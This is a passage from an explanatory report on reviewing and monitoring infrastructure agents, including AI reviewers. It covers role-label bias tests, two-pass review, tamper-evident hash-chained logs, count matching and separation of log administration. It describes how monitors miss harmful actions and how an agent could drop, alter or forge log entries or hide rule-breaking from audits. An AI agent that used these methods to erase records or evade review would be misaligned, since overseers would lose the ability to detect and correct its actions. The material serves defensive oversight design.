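| **Not flagged as "service account"** | 10 | 40 |

The reviewer flagged 150 of the 200 actions (75%) under the neutral label and 130 (65%) under the maintenance label. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the company can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 40 actions on which the reviewer changed its answer. If the label made no difference, about 20 should have changed in each direction. The test statistic is

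(30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10

The maintenance label probably makes this reviewer miss more, since a difference this large would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the label had no effect (p ≈ 0.002). The size of the effect is less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 percentage points.

An AI reviewer may give different answers to the same question, so the company should also run the neutral version twice to see how often the answer changes without a new label. The company should count a flag only if the reviewer identifies the actual harm, because a model can raise a flag for the wrong reason.

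Half of the human reviewers should see a given action under one role label and half under the other, as in the eye-tracking study, because a reviewer shown both versions would remember the action. The test actions should also be mixed in with ordinary work, because reviewers who know that half of what they see is harmful will miss fewer harmful actions than usual.

The company then needs to repeat the test with harmless actions, because a reviewer that flags everything would catch all the harm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that AI monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 12% of harmless actions under the neutral label and 8% under the maintenance label. The maintenance label has then made it less likely to flag actions of either kind, with four fewer false alarms per 100 harmless actions and ten more misses per 100 harmful ones.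 If the false-alarm rate is 12% under both labels, the maintenance label leads to more misses without reducing false alarms.

### Reviewing the effect before the role

The simplest response to a bad result is to hide the role from the reviewer. Guerra and colleagues point out that clinical trials often do something similar by not telling the people who assess patients which treatment each patient received. Removing information may also work better than warning a reviewer about it. *Trusting the Tool* describes research in which withholding unverifiable comments from AI reviewers protected them better than telling them to distrust the comments.

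But a role can also reveal that an action is out of place. Restarting a payment service might be normal for an engineer but very odd for a log collector. A reviewer who doesn't know the role could miss this, or could mistake a nightly backup for data theft.

The false-expert experiment showed a similar drawback. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told not to defer to earlier verdicts, the false expert overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but an expert's claim also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%. Brown and colleagues found that about a third of such corrections came from better investigation, so the instruction probably led the model to discard some useful information.

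A two-pass review can use the role without letting it affect the first impression. In the first pass, the reviewer asks only what the action changes and whether someone can undo it, without seeing the account name, role, stated reason or earlier verdicts. The reviewer records the possible harm before starting the second pass.

In the second pass, the reviewer sees the role, the job's approved settings and any independent evidence, and decides whether these explain the effect. The approved settings matter more than the job title. Judges in the experiment by Guerra and colleagues gave high ratings to 73.3% of answers known to be correct, but to 97.5% when they could see the right answer. An accurate list of what a job should do may help a reviewer in the same way. The reviewer can raise the recorded level of concern for any reason, but can lower it only by citing independent evidence.

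Suppose the dependency-update bot proposes a new version of a package that formats dates. In the first pass, the reviewer notes that the update runs a new program during installation and contacts an internet address. In the second, the reviewer considers the bot's role, which explains why it is bringing in outside code but not why a date formatter needs the internet, so the reviewer holds the update until someone finds out. A reviewer who began by seeing this as a "routine version update" might have looked only at the version number.

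An AI reviewer should do the two passes in separate sessions. The second session should include the list of effects from the first, but not a conclusion such as "harmful", which could sway the reviewer in the same way as the false expert.

Two passes take more time, and many legitimate actions will look alarming in the first. The company can leave repetitive work to its automatic checks and reserve both passes for actions that already require human review. Hiding the role may also fail, since a reviewer can guess it from a file name such as "nightly-backup".

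None of these studies tested the proposed two-pass procedure. The company can check it by running the label-swap test on the whole process, with the labels appearing only in the second pass. If the reviewer in the example still flags 75% of harmful actions under one label and 65% under the other, the first pass is not preventing the labels from swaying the reviewer.

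## Keeping records out of reach of the agents they describe

Reviewers can only judge the actions they know about. If the log collector drops an action, the sampler cannot pick it, and no baseline or automatic check will flag it. The agents that produce and protect records therefore need different treatment from other agents.

### When the failing agent holds the evidence

Most infrastructure agents leave traces in records that other programs keep. If the dependency-update bot adds a bad package, the repository still shows the change. But a faulty logging or monitoring agent can erase the traces of other agents' actions and of its own fault. A faulty backup job can destroy the older copies that would show what changed.

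In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents disrupted the collection of security logs. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, quoted by Business Insider, the problem lasted from 2 to 19 September. It affected Entra and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks. Microsoft started investigating on 6 September and did not finish the repair until the 30th, according to Techzine. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company fixed the problem by undoing a change to the service. A customer who found no sign of an intruder in those weeks' logs could not rule one out, because entries might be missing.

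Closer inspection can give an attacker more reason to remove records. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can break a rule and then try to hide it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage more thorough concealment of the rest. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a company should protect its records before relying on random reviews to deter violations.

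### One event on its way to an alert

Suppose the backup job deletes forty off-site backups at 02:40. It writes an entry in a log file on its server, and the log collector sends the entry to the central store. Monitoring software reads the store and alerts an analyst. Somebody could interfere at any of these steps.

| Step | Who could drop the event | Who could alter it | Who could invent one |
|---|---|---|---|
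| Backup job writes the entry | The job, by writing nothing | The job, by recording forty deletions as four | The job, by reporting a backup it never made |
| Entry waits on the server | An administrator, or the server itself when its disk fills up | An administrator | An administrator |
| Collector sends the entry | The collector, through a fault, a filter or a takeover | The collector | The collector, or anyone whose records it accepts |
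| Central store keeps it | The store's administrators, or a rule that deletes old entries | The store's administrators | Anyone with a credential that can write there |
| Monitoring software raises an alert | Anyone who can edit the alert rules | Anyone who can edit the alert's wording or priority | Anyone who can send false events to the store |

The off-site storage service also records deletions. That record is independent evidence, as long as the backup job's credential cannot change the service's logging settings.

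### Three documented gaps

The tj-actions attacker exploited a gap in GitHub's audit log, which left out tag changes for organisations on its free plan. Gil and colleagues found that the attacker had also exploited this gap in the earlier attack on reviewdog. The attacker's new tags pointed to code from a copy of the repository, and the account that had made the copy no longer existed when the researchers looked for it. A company can detect tag changes itself by running a separate job that lists every tag and its commit each hour and stores the list outside GitHub, although the job would miss a tag that somebody moved and restored between two lists.

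Bashi AI could no longer use Claude Code transcripts to trace the agents' part in earlier approvals, because Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days. The company's GitHub plan also did not include the audit-log interface. Manji had to reconstruct past changes to the protection settings from the surviving transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write.

That change log was wrong about four pull requests that a script merged on 1 October. It recorded all four as having passed CI, but three had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary status instead of the test result, so this was a mistake and not a cover-up. Manji found the mistake by checking GitHub's own records. Copying each transcript to separate storage when a session ends would have prevented the loss, but not the errors in the change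 log.

The third gap was in Fluent Bit, a widely used open-source program that collects logs and forwards them to a central store. CERT/CC's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (November 2025) described flaws that could let an attacker forge records, send them to the wrong destination, or crash the program. Two of the flaws could also let an attacker run code. In one case, the program could fail to enforce the usernames and passwords that operators had set up for incoming logs. Operators trusted this setting, but trying to connect without a password would have shown that it had no effect.

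Oligo Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit expose cloud environments to remote takeover* warns that an attacker could choose which events the collector recorded, erase incriminating entries and add believable false ones. One flaw had been present for more than eight years. Oligo, which found the flaws, sells security software and has an interest in emphasising the danger, but these are realistic consequences of losing control of a log collector. Fluent Bit (2025) listed no reported exploitation of the issues it reviewed.

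The sources disagree about which versions of Fluent Bit are safe. Oligo recommended 4.1.1 or 4.0.12, while its maintainers listed 4.1.1 and 4.0.13. An analysis in the oss-sec mailing list thread *5 CVE's fixed in Fluent Bit* concluded that one flaw was not fully fixed until 4.0.13 and still partly affected 4.1.1. CERT/CC lists all five flaws as fixed in 4.2.0, so a company should run that version or a later one.

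### What a hash chain can show

A hash chain uses the kind of calculation that gives each Git commit its hash. The result is called a digest, and each entry's digest covers both the new event and the previous digest. If eₙ is the nth event and H is the hash function, then

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing an old event therefore changes its digest and every later one.

Suppose a log records how many gigabytes the backup job copies each night. A toy hash function computes each new digest by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding the gigabytes, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting digest is 1. The job copies 200 GB, then 215, then 200, and an attacker later changes the 215 to 200 in the log to hide the extra data.

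| Night | True entry | Digest | Entry after the edit | Recalculated digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 GB | 5 | 200 GB | 5 |
| 2 | 215 GB | 48 | 200 GB | 33 |
| 3 | 200 GB | 31 | 200 GB | 27 |

If the attacker edits only the entry, anyone who recalculates the second digest gets 33 and sees that the log still shows 48. A more careful attacker also replaces the later digests, which makes the log consistent again. The log then ends in 27 instead of 31, but only someone who kept the original final digest somewhere else can detect the change.

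Now suppose the job had originally reported 200 GB on the second night. The chain would have ended in 27, the outside copy would also be 27, and the check would pass. It would also pass if the job had written no entry that night, since a log of two 200 GB entries ends in 33 and the outside copy would also be 33.

The toy function has only 101 possible digests, so an attacker could easily find another entry with the same digest. A real chain uses a function such as SHA-256, which is designed to make that infeasible.

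The outside copy protects only the entries that came before it. If the company exports the newest digest every hour, an attacker can still rewrite up to an hour of entries. The company also has to send the entries themselves off the server quickly. In the Gheist campaign, the attacker deleted the record of each run within seconds.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for hash-chained records of AI agents, states that it does not try to guarantee completeness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an append-only log runs in the same trust domain, people who rely on it still have to trust its operator. If the company wants to convince an outside auditor, somebody outside the company should hold the digest.

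### Matching counts and sending test events

To find missing events, the company needs a second record to compare with the first. Each server can number its events and report the latest number by a route that bypasses the collector. Suppose a server numbers 5,000 events in an hour, and the store receives 4,990 of them plus two that have no matching number. Comparing only the totals would give eight missing events, but matching the event numbers shows that ten are missing and that two came from somewhere else.

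A few events will arrive late, so the company should wait some time before raising an alert. Matching also cannot reveal an event that the server never numbered. For important actions, the company should compare the agent's log with a record from the system that carried out the action. If the storage service recorded 40 deletions and the backup job's log lists only 4, the company should investigate the other 36.

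Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends matching in both directions against a record that every relevant action must reach. In an invented example, a firm requires a person to approve each external email that its AI agent sends with an attachment. The agent's log shows a confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the agent broke the rule. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule. Even perfect matching cannot rule out an action that avoided both records.

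Test events check the whole path to the analyst. Every ten minutes, a scheduler separate from the collector could create a harmless event on each server, and another program could confirm that it reached the store. A few of these events should also trigger a real alert. If a test event fails to arrive, the checking program should notify someone through a channel that does not depend on the logging system.

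If a fault drops 5% of events at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 test events will go missing. Sending one every ten minutes takes a little over eight hours. A fault that affects only one kind of event could go undetected, so the tests should cover several kinds. An attacker who controls the collector could forward the test events and drop the real ones, so tests are better at finding faults than attacks. Matching counts is more useful against an attacker, unless the attacker also controls the numbering.

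### Separate storage and separate administrators

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* treats logs, log settings and logging tools as audit information that needs protection. Its basic control requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert chosen people when any of these happens. Optional additions include storing logs on a physically separate system, requiring two people to approve deletions, and running the log store on a different operating system from the system it records, so that one flaw cannot compromise both.

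The company can also keep logs on write-once media, where the hardware prevents anyone from changing them. NIST does not count tapes or USB drives with a write-protection switch as write-once, since somebody can turn the switch off. Many cloud providers offer a software version, in which the service blocks deletion of a file before a set date. That is weaker than hardware, but it would stop someone with a stolen backup key from erasing last month's logs. Write-once storage also preserves false entries, so the company still has to check entries against other records.

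NIST also advises against letting every administrator manage the logs, because someone whose own actions are under audit could switch off logging or change the records. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* lists this restriction in NIST's standard control sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. Open Security Architecture assigns separate storage to the high-impact set and does not assign write-once media to any set.

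At the imaginary company, the infrastructure lead could run the servers and the security operations lead could run the log store, and neither would hold the other's credentials. The collector's credential should let it add entries to the store but not read, change or delete them. Someone who cannot administer the servers should have to approve any change to the collector's settings. A company with three engineers may not be able to divide the work this way. It could pay an outside service to hold the logs, or at least send the newest digest to someone with no access to its systems.

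### Cost and privacy

Keeping every log is expensive, and the most detailed ones are often the least useful. In *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from eight other countries recommend keeping recent logs in fast, searchable storage and moving older ones to cheaper storage. They also suggest filtering what goes to log-analysis software.

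The agencies warn that default retention periods are often too short, because an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Systems may also overwrite old logs when they run out of space, even if the written policy requires keeping them. A company that produces 20 GB of logs a day would need about 11 TB to store 18 months of them. It could keep 90 days, or 1.8 TB, in fast storage and the rest in cheaper storage. The hourly SHA-256 digests that protect the chain would add less than half a megabyte over the same 18 months.

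Privacy is a harder objection. Logs can contain customers' details and staff members' movements, and an AI agent's transcript may include whole documents. A central store of all this is also attractive to thieves. ASD's ACSC advises giving people access only to the logs they need for their work. The company can also collect less. For example, it can record that the backup job copied a payroll file, and the file's size, without recording anyone's salary.

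Encryption helps when the content itself may matter. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of entries by default and can reveal one event to an auditor without revealing the others. The company could also use a separate key for each customer's data and destroy the key once it has no reason to keep that data. The hash chain would still work if its digests covered the encrypted text. Digests of the original text would be risky, because someone could discover a salary by hashing likely figures until one matched. The company should get a lawyer's answer on whether destroying a key satisfies a legal duty to delete data before it chooses write-once storage.

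The law may also require some records. According to Zhao, the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, so a company could comply and still lack the evidence it needs.

### What to keep first

ASD's ACSC ranks log sources by how likely attackers are to target a system and how much harm they could do there. Critical systems and data come first, followed by internet-facing services and identity servers. Build systems and privileged monitoring tools come seventh of 16, above ordinary users' computers. For cloud services, the agencies also prioritize logs of changes to settings and permissions.

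A company that is mainly concerned with infrastructure agents could adapt the ranking as follows:

1. Changes to permissions, log settings, alert rules and exemptions, along with any deletion of logs or backups.
2. Sign-ins by service accounts, and the creation or use of their credentials.
3. Outside records of actions with large effects, such as the storage service's list of copies and deletions, or the repository's list of merges, releases and tag changes.
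4. Transcripts of AI agents' work on actions that require human review.
5. Detailed messages from routine jobs that finished normally.

The first group takes up little space because its events are rare, and it helps explain gaps in the others. The company should keep the first three groups for at least 18 months. It could keep transcripts as long if it can protect the personal data in them. It could delete the routine messages after a few weeks, but it should first save their hourly counts so that it can still see when a server had stopped sending messages.
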